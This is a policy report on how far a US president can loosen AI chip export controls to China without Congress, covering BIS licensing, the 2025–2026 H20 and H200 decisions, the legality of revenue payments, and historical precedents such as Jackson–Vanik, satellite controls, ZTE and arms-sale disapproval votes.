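# Congressional and allied constraints on a US president's power to trade away chip export controls

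## What are chip controls, and how far can a president loosen them alone?

Chip controls are US export rules that require a license to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides on the licenses. The Biden administration introduced the current controls in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI and military computing, and tightened them several times up to January 2025.

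Since then, President Donald Trump's administration has loosened several of the controls, in some cases during trade talks with Beijing. Members of both parties in Congress have responded with bills that would write the controls into law. The Netherlands and Japan also control some exports of chipmaking machines, and no US president can lift their licensing rules. All of this affects what a president can offer Beijing in exchange for commitments, on AI safety for instance, and whether Beijing has reason to believe the offer. Under existing law, a president can do a great deal without anyone else's approval.

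### What the controls cover

The best-known controls cover AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. BIS decides which chips need a license mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to fall under the control threshold of 4,800, and its TPP is about 2,400. China has difficulty with both the quality and the volume of the chips it makes. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, stresses volume, arguing that Chinese factories cannot produce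 advanced chips in the numbers that Chinese AI companies want.

An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS put it under China-wide controls in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China has reportedly pressed Washington to relax those controls, and some experts see this memory as a key chokepoint for the Ascend chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

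Export controls also cover chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States build tools that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. Controls on equipment take effect more slowly than controls on chips because they limit what China can make in later years. BIS has also at times required licenses for the software that engineers use to design chips.

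Much of this business takes place outside the United States, but US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export rules to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip. BIS extended it in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, and in 2024 to chipmaking equipment and more kinds of chips, which brought in South Korean firms that operate in China. In principle, a Dutch machine can therefore need both Dutch and American licenses, and a US president can waive only the American requirement.

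### How a license application moves

An exporter files an application with BIS. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, BIS refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't answer is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes up the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.

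Everyone involved in Clinton's licensing procedure works for the president, who has the final say, and statute does not firmly protect the procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the executive most of its power over exports with both civil and military uses, requires "appropriate Federal agencies" to take part in licensing. But its endorsement of Clinton's procedure and its aim that BIS should generally decide within 30 days are each only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without binding force.

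The license review policy, the stated standard by which BIS judges applications, matters most to an exporter. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS rejects an application unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve it, and many companies do not bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review," BIS weighs each application on its merits. Moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market even though exporters still need a license. Pressure from senior officials can open it further. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who knew of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressing staff to speed up approvals.

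### What the law leaves to the president

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress delegated much of its power over exports to the executive, setting broad purposes but few hard rules. A president who wants to loosen chip controls can have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raise the performance threshold above which a chip needs a license. BIS can also change the license review policy or take a Chinese company off the Entity List, its register of foreign firms to which exporters need a license to ship many goods. None of these steps needs a vote in Congress.

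When most federal agencies change a rule, they must publish a proposal and take public comments, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. ECRA removes both obstacles by exempting functions under the act from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Congress included this exemption even though the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had called the same exemption in an earlier export statute unnecessary and urged its repeal.

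Congress kept a right to information. The president must tell the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee about any proposed change to the export regulations in advance, and explain the reasons. The statute sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no way to stop the change. Committees can also obtain license records that companies would rather keep confidential, and sometimes publish them. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that Mast, a Republican, had used powers under ECRA to release the records of Nvidia's and AMD's licenses for China. The licenses were at least six months old by then.

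One provision of ECRA is worded more strictly, but it seems unlikely to stop a president who wants a sale to go ahead. It requires the licensing procedure to deny any export that would have a "significant negative impact" on the US defense industrial base. The definition of such an impact includes a reduced supply of items that the Defense Department is likely to buy, but it refers to items "produced in the United States", and Nvidia's AI chips are mostly made in Taiwan. The executive also makes the assessment itself, and courts are unlikely to review it.

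### The loosening since 2025

A change in the controls can take many legal forms. The record starts with a tightening, the ban on H20 sales that the administration imposed in April 2025 and reversed in July.

| Date | Step | Legal act | What China gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban on H20 sales | BIS letter telling Nvidia that it needed a license | Nothing; this was a tightening |
| July 2025 | End of license requirement for chip design software | BIS withdrew the requirement it had imposed weeks earlier | Resumed licensing of rare earth magnets for US firms |
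| July–August 2025 | Return of H20 and AMD MI308 sales | BIS licenses, with 15% of proceeds going to the US government | US officials linked it to the magnet deal |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the rule on subsidiaries of listed firms | BIS rule | One-year suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls |
| 8 December 2025 | Decision to allow H200 sales | Presidential announcement | No concession announced |
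| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips; 25% tariff | BIS rule under ECRA; presidential proclamation under a trade statute | None stated in the BIS rule |
| May 2026 | Clearance of about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s | Individual BIS licenses | No known concession |

BIS imposed the H20 ban through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a product now needs a license and doesn't require a public rule first. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that the government told Nvidia the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", and that the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, after what Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as intense lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen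 Huang. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that the decision was part of the deal with China over magnets.

The design software case is the clearest exchange on the list. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which US manufacturers need for motors and weapons. BIS told the makers of design software that they needed licenses to export to China. China then agreed to resume licensing magnet exports, and in return BIS dropped the software requirement, which had existed for only a few weeks.

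The suspension of November 2025 followed a similar course. In late September, BIS had issued a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed firm could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, each government suspended its measure for a year.

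The H200 decision is more important, since the chip's TPP is six to seven times the H20's. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) refers to a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, and notes that Trump's announcement followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. But China announced no concession alongside it, and the administration had its own reasons for selling. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Washington to push China into building its own. Someone who believes that would lift the control without getting anything in return, so it is doubtful that the H200 decision was a bargain with China.

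The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect within six weeks. A deputy assistant secretary signed the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day it was published, without public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports to China from any other country stayed under the presumption of denial, so a chip from Taiwan has to pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review.

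The exporter has to certify a good deal in return:

- Sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity from chips for US users.
- The total processing performance of the chips it ships to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers of the same product since launch.
- The buyer is not a military user, screens its own customers, and will keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.
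- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment there.

Khawam estimates that the cap would still allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

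The records that Mast released list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The records carry the status "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

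China caused much of the delay. It had told its companies in 2025 not to buy the H20, and when the H200 became available it told them to pause their orders. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that by August 2026 China was admitting H200s case by case, and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. The announcement, which gave no reason, came a day after the US government issued new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and a few days after Huang's resignation.

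### Are the payments legal?

Two of these steps required payments from the companies: 15% of the proceeds from the H20 and MI308, and 25% of the value of the H200 and its equivalents. The law does firmly prohibit certain charges on exports. ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state.

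The 15% payment had the weaker legal basis, since it rested on a deal with the companies. Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025) quotes several former officials who pointed to the fee ban, one of whom called the legal authority "murky" even if the deals stood outside the licensing process. Reason's *Trump administration plans to tax more American companies on overseas sales* (2025) reports that Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the deal was likely legal under *Peck v. Lowe*, a 1918 Supreme Court decision, if one sets aside the separation of powers. But *Peck* concerned a general income tax that happened to fall on an exporter, while the 15% payment applied only to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country. The separation of powers is also a serious objection, because only Congress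 can authorize a tax.

On 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The BIS rule, published the next day, required chips for China to come to the United States for testing, so customs can collect the tariff when they arrive from Taiwan. Formally, the tariff has no connection to the export license.

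The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) goes through the arguments on each side. Defenders can argue that the tariff might also catch some chips that stay in the country, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in America. Courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president impose tariffs, but it observed that Section 232 does authorize duties. Critics reply that the proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, consumer products, public bodies and any other use the commerce secretary thinks helpful. That may leave only the chips bound for China, which enter the US only because BIS requires the detour. If so, the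 tariff does nothing to reduce imports.

The critics have the stronger argument on substance. The defense depends on domestic chips that pay the tariff and American-made chips that escape it, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether either kind exists. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the H20 could travel straight from Taiwan to China, so the government could claim that nobody had exported it "from any State" and that the Export Clause did not apply. That defense is weaker for the H200, because routing it through the United States, which gave the payment the form of an import tariff, also made the chip an export from American soil.

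ECRA's exemption does not bar every lawsuit, but a court may never rule on the question. Dong argues that judges can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has broken a clear and specific statutory command. Dong also argues that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and US customers who face higher prices could all show the injury that a lawsuit requires. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses. As of March 2026, the only case the Congressional Research Service mentioned was one in which two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court for access to company records. The Service concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may settle the matter in practice.

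If the critics won, the government would lose the payments from Nvidia, but the president could still grant the licenses, free of charge or in return for something else. The two firmest limits in existing law cover only fees on license applications and taxes on exports, so they would not stop a president from asking Beijing for a commitment in return.

### What a president can promise

Asking something of Beijing in this way is called linkage, which means making a concession on one matter, such as chip controls, depend on the other side's concession on another, such as AI safety commitments. The United States long held that national security export controls were not negotiable. Washington broke with that position in the exchanges of 2025, when it obtained magnets and rare earths. None of the steps in the table secured a Chinese commitment on AI.

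An offer of linkage can contain different kinds of promises. The simplest is to lift a control, which a president can do alone and quickly. The BIS rule came six weeks after Trump's announcement. China can check that the promise was kept by reading the new rule and watching for licenses. Delivery is less certain because a license allows a company to sell but doesn't require it to, as Nvidia's halt in November 2026 showed.

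A promise to keep the control lifted is much weaker, because the powers that make it easy to loosen controls also make it easy to tighten them. BIS can amend a rule overnight or send another letter. The January rule also lets it withdraw a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for exporters using that laboratory until they find another. The H20 restriction was supposed to last indefinitely but was gone in three months, and Beijing has little reason to think a permission would last longer. The next president will inherit the same powers. Congress can also intervene, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a pending bill, would cancel existing licenses for H200-class chips.

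The president may also promise not to add new controls. This is legally the easiest option because it requires no action, and there are signs that the administration has already taken it. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that BIS held back measures against China during the 2025 tariff talks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, also cites reports that Commerce refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese technology firms. But Beijing cannot easily tell which rules BIS has chosen not to write, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as new. Washington could see the subsidiaries rule of September 2025 as closing a loophole in an old control, but Beijing treated it as an escalation during a truce and responded within two weeks.

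## What happened when Congress tried to hold earlier presidents to a restriction?

Earlier presidents also wanted to ease restrictions on foreign countries, and Congress often tried to stop them. It has mostly used four devices:

- A flat prohibition forbids an act and gives the president no way around the ban.
- A prohibition with a waiver forbids the act unless the president certifies that certain conditions hold.
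- Review with disapproval makes the president notify Congress and wait. The act then goes ahead unless both houses pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.
- An informal hold is a senior committee member's refusal to clear an act during consultations. It has no legal force.

The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows its review procedure from the law on arms sales. Congress has never used a joint resolution of disapproval under that law to block a sale. Prohibitions have worked better, though Congress has struggled to keep them in the final text of a bill.

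### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

*The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005) traces the dispute to August 1972, when the Soviet Union began requiring citizens who wanted to emigrate to repay the cost of their higher education. The fees could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who hoped to leave for Israel or the United States. President Richard Nixon's administration was then negotiating a trade agreement with Moscow, which the two governments signed that October. The agreement promised the Soviet Union most-favored-nation status, which means only the ordinary tariffs that most countries pay.

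Nixon needed legislation to lower the tariffs, which gave Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik a chance to attach conditions. Their amendment to the trade bill denied ordinary tariffs, government credits and trade agreements to communist countries that stopped their citizens from leaving or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave. The House adopted it by 319 votes to 80 in December 1973, and the Senate by 88 to 0 a year later. The amendment became law when President Gerald Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, even though the Soviet Union had stopped collecting its exit fees in late 1972.

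The amendment let a president waive the ban for a country by reporting to Congress that the waiver would promote free emigration and that he had received assurances about the country's future conduct. The waiver needed renewing every year, and Congress could disapprove the renewal. So Ford could still deliver the tariffs Nixon had promised, provided Moscow gave the assurances.

Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, spent much of 1974 trying to arrange this. According to the State Department's official history, he reached an informal agreement with Jackson in October. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote to Kissinger denying that his government had given any assurances, and in December Moscow published the letter while Congress was still debating the bill.

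Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had breakfast with Kissinger on the day of publication. Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, wrote that he called the legislation an open attempt to interfere in Soviet internal affairs. But he was most specific about a separate bill, which limited US Export-Import Bank credits to $300 million over four years and let the president raise the limit only with the consent of both houses. Kissinger seemed not to know about the limit and telephoned his deputy to ask whether it was real. Dobrynin also complained that Nixon had promised to veto discriminatory legislation, while Ford's administration had not protested even once.

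On 11 January Kissinger told Ford that the Soviets would not accept the new conditions and considered themselves released from their obligations under the 1972 agreement. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Ford replied that this also ended Soviet repayment of wartime lend-lease debts.

Members of Congress were surprised by the Soviet withdrawal from the trade agreement, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975). Jackson and Vanik soon argued that the credit limit had caused it. In JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*, Jackson said that emigration did not "loom that large compared with credits". Dobrynin's record gives this some support, and the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* puts Soviet hopes at up to $40 billion in credits.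 But in the note that Kissinger described to Ford, the Soviets rejected any statement linking tariffs to emigration. The credit limit and the emigration link probably both mattered. In either case, Congress had set new terms on benefits that Moscow thought it had already secured from a president.

About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975. In his January 1975 State of the Union address, printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975), Ford said that well-meant legal restrictions could have the opposite result, and cited Soviet trade as the latest example. But the decline had begun before the amendment became law, so the law can't explain all of it.

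The waiver was more useful with other governments. Pregelj counts 25 countries that received one between 1975 and 2005, starting with Romania in 1975 and including China in 1979. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush finally granted one to the Soviet Union, which made it eligible for up to $1 billion in credit guarantees to buy American food. A White House statement archived by the American Presidency Project cites an estimated 360,000 emigrants that year and Soviet assurances that the emigration policy would continue. The encyclopedia entry ties the surges in Jewish emigration in 1978–1979 and 1989–1991 to Moscow's interest in trade, although Gorbachev's reforms might have opened the borders in the second period anyway.

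Congress never overturned a waiver. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the House voted every year from 1990 to 1992 to end China's waiver, but the Senate never agreed. In 1992 both houses passed two bills restricting China's tariff status, but Bush vetoed them and the Senate upheld the vetoes.

The amendment also lasted long after Russia had met its terms. President Bill Clinton certified in 1994 that Russia fully complied, but Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until December 2012. By then it had little practical effect. Countries with conditional status had the same trade advantages as others and were very unlikely to lose them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing Jackson-Vanik Amendment*. Congress acted because Russia had joined the World Trade Organization and American exporters risked missing the benefits. Members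 used the repeal bill to pass the Magnitsky Act, which sanctioned Russians involved in human rights abuses. The combined bill passed by 365 to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. Russia responded by banning Americans from adopting Russian children.

### Satellites and the munitions list

The satellite case is closer to chip controls because Congress took a decision about exports to China away from the Commerce Department. In the 1990s, American companies launched commercial satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. A law passed after Tiananmen barred these launches unless the president found them in the national interest, and both Bush and Clinton repeatedly did. In 1996 Clinton also moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which covers military goods, to Commerce's looser controls.

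That same year, a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from two US manufacturers helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 1999. The NDAA is the annual defense policy bill, and members often attach other measures to it because it passes every year. As Khawam recounts, the act reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and returned them to the State Department's control. It passed by 373 to 50 in the House and 96 to 2 in the Senate. Clinton objected to the satellite provision but signed the act.

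After that, no president could loosen the controls on satellites by having Commerce rewrite a rule. The law did not forbid exports, though, so Clinton could still link export licenses to a security commitment, and he soon did. In November 2000, China promised not to help other countries build ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return, the administration agreed to waive sanctions over past missile sales and to resume processing licenses for launches in China.

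The executive branch ended the bargain in less than a year. In September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration found that a Chinese company had sent missile technology to Pakistan, which it saw as a broken promise. It imposed sanctions on the company and stopped the licenses. Chinese satellite operators turned to European manufacturers, one of which built satellites without the American parts that would have required US approval, and China developed its own satellites. David Sacks predicted much the same for Huawei when he argued for selling chips to China.

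American satellite makers complained for years about lost sales. In the NDAA for fiscal 2013, Congress again let the president decide which satellites belonged on the munitions list. This restored presidents' discretion over exports to most of the world after 14 years, but satellites taken off the list still could not be sent to China or launched there without a waiver. To grant one, the president had to find that the export was in the national interest and notify Congress 30 days in advance.

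### ZTE and the missing ban

The ZTE case is the closest precedent for the H20 and H200 decisions, because in it a president eased an export penalty during trade talks with Xi Jinping. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and barred US companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks.

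On 13 May Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. Within a week, China dropped an investigation into imports of American sorghum. The Commerce Department then agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department.

Senators from both parties added an amendment to the NDAA that would have restored the ban on ZTE, and in June the Senate passed the bill by 85 to 10. The House version only stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE equipment. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, while the two chambers were still negotiating, and a week later the negotiators dropped the Senate's amendment and kept a limit on government purchases. Trump signed the bill in August. The same act contained ECRA, which gives the executive most of its present power over chip exports.

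The 85 to 10 vote probably overstates support for a ban, because senators were voting on the whole defense bill and knew negotiators from both chambers would rewrite it. After ZTE had paid the fine and BIS had let its suppliers sell to it again, a ban would also have meant shutting the company down a second time.

US officials expected the relief for ZTE to help the American chip company Qualcomm get the Chinese approval it needed to buy NXP, a Dutch rival. China never approved the deal, and Qualcomm abandoned it in late July.

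### Fifty years of arms-sale votes

In 1974, Congress first gave itself the power to block major arms sales by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional. Congress rewrote the arms-sale law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Blocking a sale over a president's veto therefore required two-thirds of each house instead of a simple majority.

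The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) describes the current procedure. The president has to notify Congress 30 days before completing a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners. In the Senate, any supporter of a disapproval resolution can move to bring it out of committee if the committee doesn't act within ten days. The law then limits debate to ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster, or prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. In the House, supporters have no comparable way to force a resolution out of committee. A president can also skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires the sale and giving a detailed justification.

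By May 2022, members of Congress had introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022). Khawam puts the number at about 300 by early 2026. None has blocked a sale. The total exaggerates how often Congress seriously tried, because senators introduced about 60 of the resolutions on a single day in September 1976, and most died in committee.

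Congress came closest in the 1980s, when presidents made concessions to win narrow votes:

- In 1981 the House voted by 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate then rejected the resolution by 52 to 48. Congress later required Reagan to certify that those commitments had been met before he delivered the planes.
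- In 1985 a joint resolution on arms for Jordan became law, the only one that ever has. It delayed the sale until March 1986 unless Jordan and Israel began direct peace talks. Reagan accepted the delay, and later shelved the sale.
- In 1986 both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 and 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package. The Senate then failed to override him by a single vote.

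Saudi Arabia received its other missiles in 1986 but not the Stingers, the weapon Congress objected to most. A resolution can therefore change a sale without becoming law if a president needs a few more votes to sustain a veto.

In 2019 Trump had enough support from Republican senators that he did not need to make concessions. That May, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to complete 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, some of which Senator Robert Menendez had been holding up for about a year. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, the most prominent by 53 to 45, and the House passed three. Trump vetoed those three. The Senate's attempts to override him fell far short of two-thirds, with 45 votes to 40 on one of them, and the Gulf governments kept their weapons.

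Disapproval votes bring opposition into public view. Two resolutions to block arms sales to Israel failed in April 2026, by 40 to 59 and 36 to 63, according to Senator Markey's office in *Sen. Markey Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2026). Most Democratic senators voted to block the sales, the Associated Press reported in *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026). Israel could learn from those votes that a future Democratic president might be less willing to sell it arms.

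### Holds before the formal notice

Congress has had more effect on arms sales before the formal process starts. Since 1976, the executive has given the foreign affairs committees confidential notice of a planned sale before sending the formal notification required by law. Under the State Department's current system, the confidential notice comes 20 to 40 days before the formal one. Committee staff can ask who will use the weapons and for what purpose, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a hold on the sale. Khawam cites a 2020 report by the department's inspector general, which found that the department "generally will not" send the formal notification while a hold is in place.

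This arrangement gives Congress time and information, and it lets the president drop or change a sale without embarrassing the buyer. The Congressional Research Service finds that opposition during consultations has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

But the executive can ignore a hold. In February 2025 the administration sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold, and Congress's only legal remedy was a joint resolution of disapproval. In September 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks announced a hold on a $2.8 billion sale of bombs to Israel. Lee (2026), in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs*, reported that it was unlikely to affect the outcome. Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare an emergency, as he had done for a sale of nearly $3 billion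 the year before. Two days later, Everett and Mueller (2026), in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel*, reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen had been withholding her consent since July. So her objection had lasted for weeks, even under an administration willing to override holds.

After the 2019 emergency declaration, members of both parties threatened to abolish the president's emergency power over arms sales. Khawam argues that fear of such reforms is one reason administrations usually respect holds. If so, a hold gets much of its force from the chance that Congress will pass something stronger, and it weakens when a president expects to win every vote.

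### Sanctions relief for Iran and Rusal

Congress used review with disapproval again in 2015, while President Barack Obama's administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required Obama to submit any agreement to Congress and barred him from easing statutory sanctions during the review. Obama first threatened to veto the bill, then accepted a softer version. The Senate passed it 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25.

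Republicans controlled both houses when the deal arrived that July, and most members opposed it. The House rejected a resolution to approve it by 269 to 162. In the Senate, 58 members voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, but they needed 60 because the review act, unlike the arms sales law, allowed a filibuster. Obama therefore did not have to use his veto. The deal took effect with the support of 42 senators, while a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate.

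The Iran nuclear deal's weak support in Congress mattered later. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that revoking the deal would violate international law. The agreement gave Iran some protection by allowing it to stop carrying out its commitments if the United States reimposed sanctions. Trump withdrew in May 2018 without needing a vote, and the review act, which had failed to stop Obama from making the concession, did not stop Trump from reversing it. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then gradually exceeded them.

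Congress used a similar procedure for Russia in the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017, which wrote existing sanctions into law and required the president to give Congress at least 30 days to review any significant easing. The House passed it 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2, and Trump signed it while calling it "seriously flawed". President Vladimir Putin ordered the United States to cut 755 staff from its missions in Russia. Dmitry Medvedev, the Russian prime minister, said Trump had shown total weakness by giving up executive power to Congress. Medvedev seems to have concluded that a friendlier president could no longer improve relations.

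The procedure's main test came over Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers. In April 2018 the Treasury Department sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal, and aluminum prices jumped. In December the Treasury told Congress it would lift the sanctions on Rusal and two related companies because Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stake in Rusal's parent company to less than half. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting them, easily enough to override a veto. But only 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required, and in January 2019 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the companies while keeping those on Deripaska.

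It is harder to say whether the law discouraged Trump from offering Moscow more. He had often spoken of improving relations with Russia, but he did not end the main sanctions in that term. Fear of losing a vote in Congress may have contributed. Other things may have too, such as the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, which would have made any concession politically damaging.

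### Which devices bound a president?

Ranked from strongest to weakest by what they did in practice, the devices look like this:

| Device | Cases | Effect on the president |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | ZTE amendment (never enacted) | Would have removed the choice; Congress dropped it |
| Statutory change of control list | Satellites, fiscal 1999 | Ended loosening by Commerce rule; State could still grant licenses |
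| Prohibition with waiver | Jackson–Vanik; satellites for China after 2013 | Bound Ford; strength depends on the waiver's conditions |
| Informal hold | Arms sales | Delayed or changed sales when the administration cooperated |
| Review with disapproval | Arms sales, Iran, Rusal | Raised the political cost; blocked nothing over a president's opposition |

This report ranks the flat prohibition on its legal form because the ZTE amendment never became law. In these cases, Congress came closest to enacting a prohibition when it reclassified satellites, which limited three presidents over 14 years.

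Waivers vary a great deal in what they require. The national-interest waiver for satellite launches required only the president's own judgment, so it did little to restrain Bush or Clinton. Jackson–Vanik required assurances from a foreign government, which Ford could not supply himself, and the ban held for as long as Moscow refused to give them.

Whether a hold or a formal review is the stronger constraint depends on the president. Holds have probably changed more sales than resolutions have, but they do little to restrain an administration that is ready to bypass them. Formal review at least guarantees a delay and some publicity, provided that the law has no emergency exception, but a majority can object without being able to stop anything. Opponents of the Saudi sales, the Iran deal and the Rusal decision each had a majority in both houses and still failed to block them.

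The strong devices became law as part of larger bills that presidents wanted to sign, a trade bill in 1974 and a defense bill in 1998. The ZTE amendment was also part of a defense bill, but the White House got it removed before the final vote. A large majority in one chamber is therefore weak evidence that a restriction will survive.

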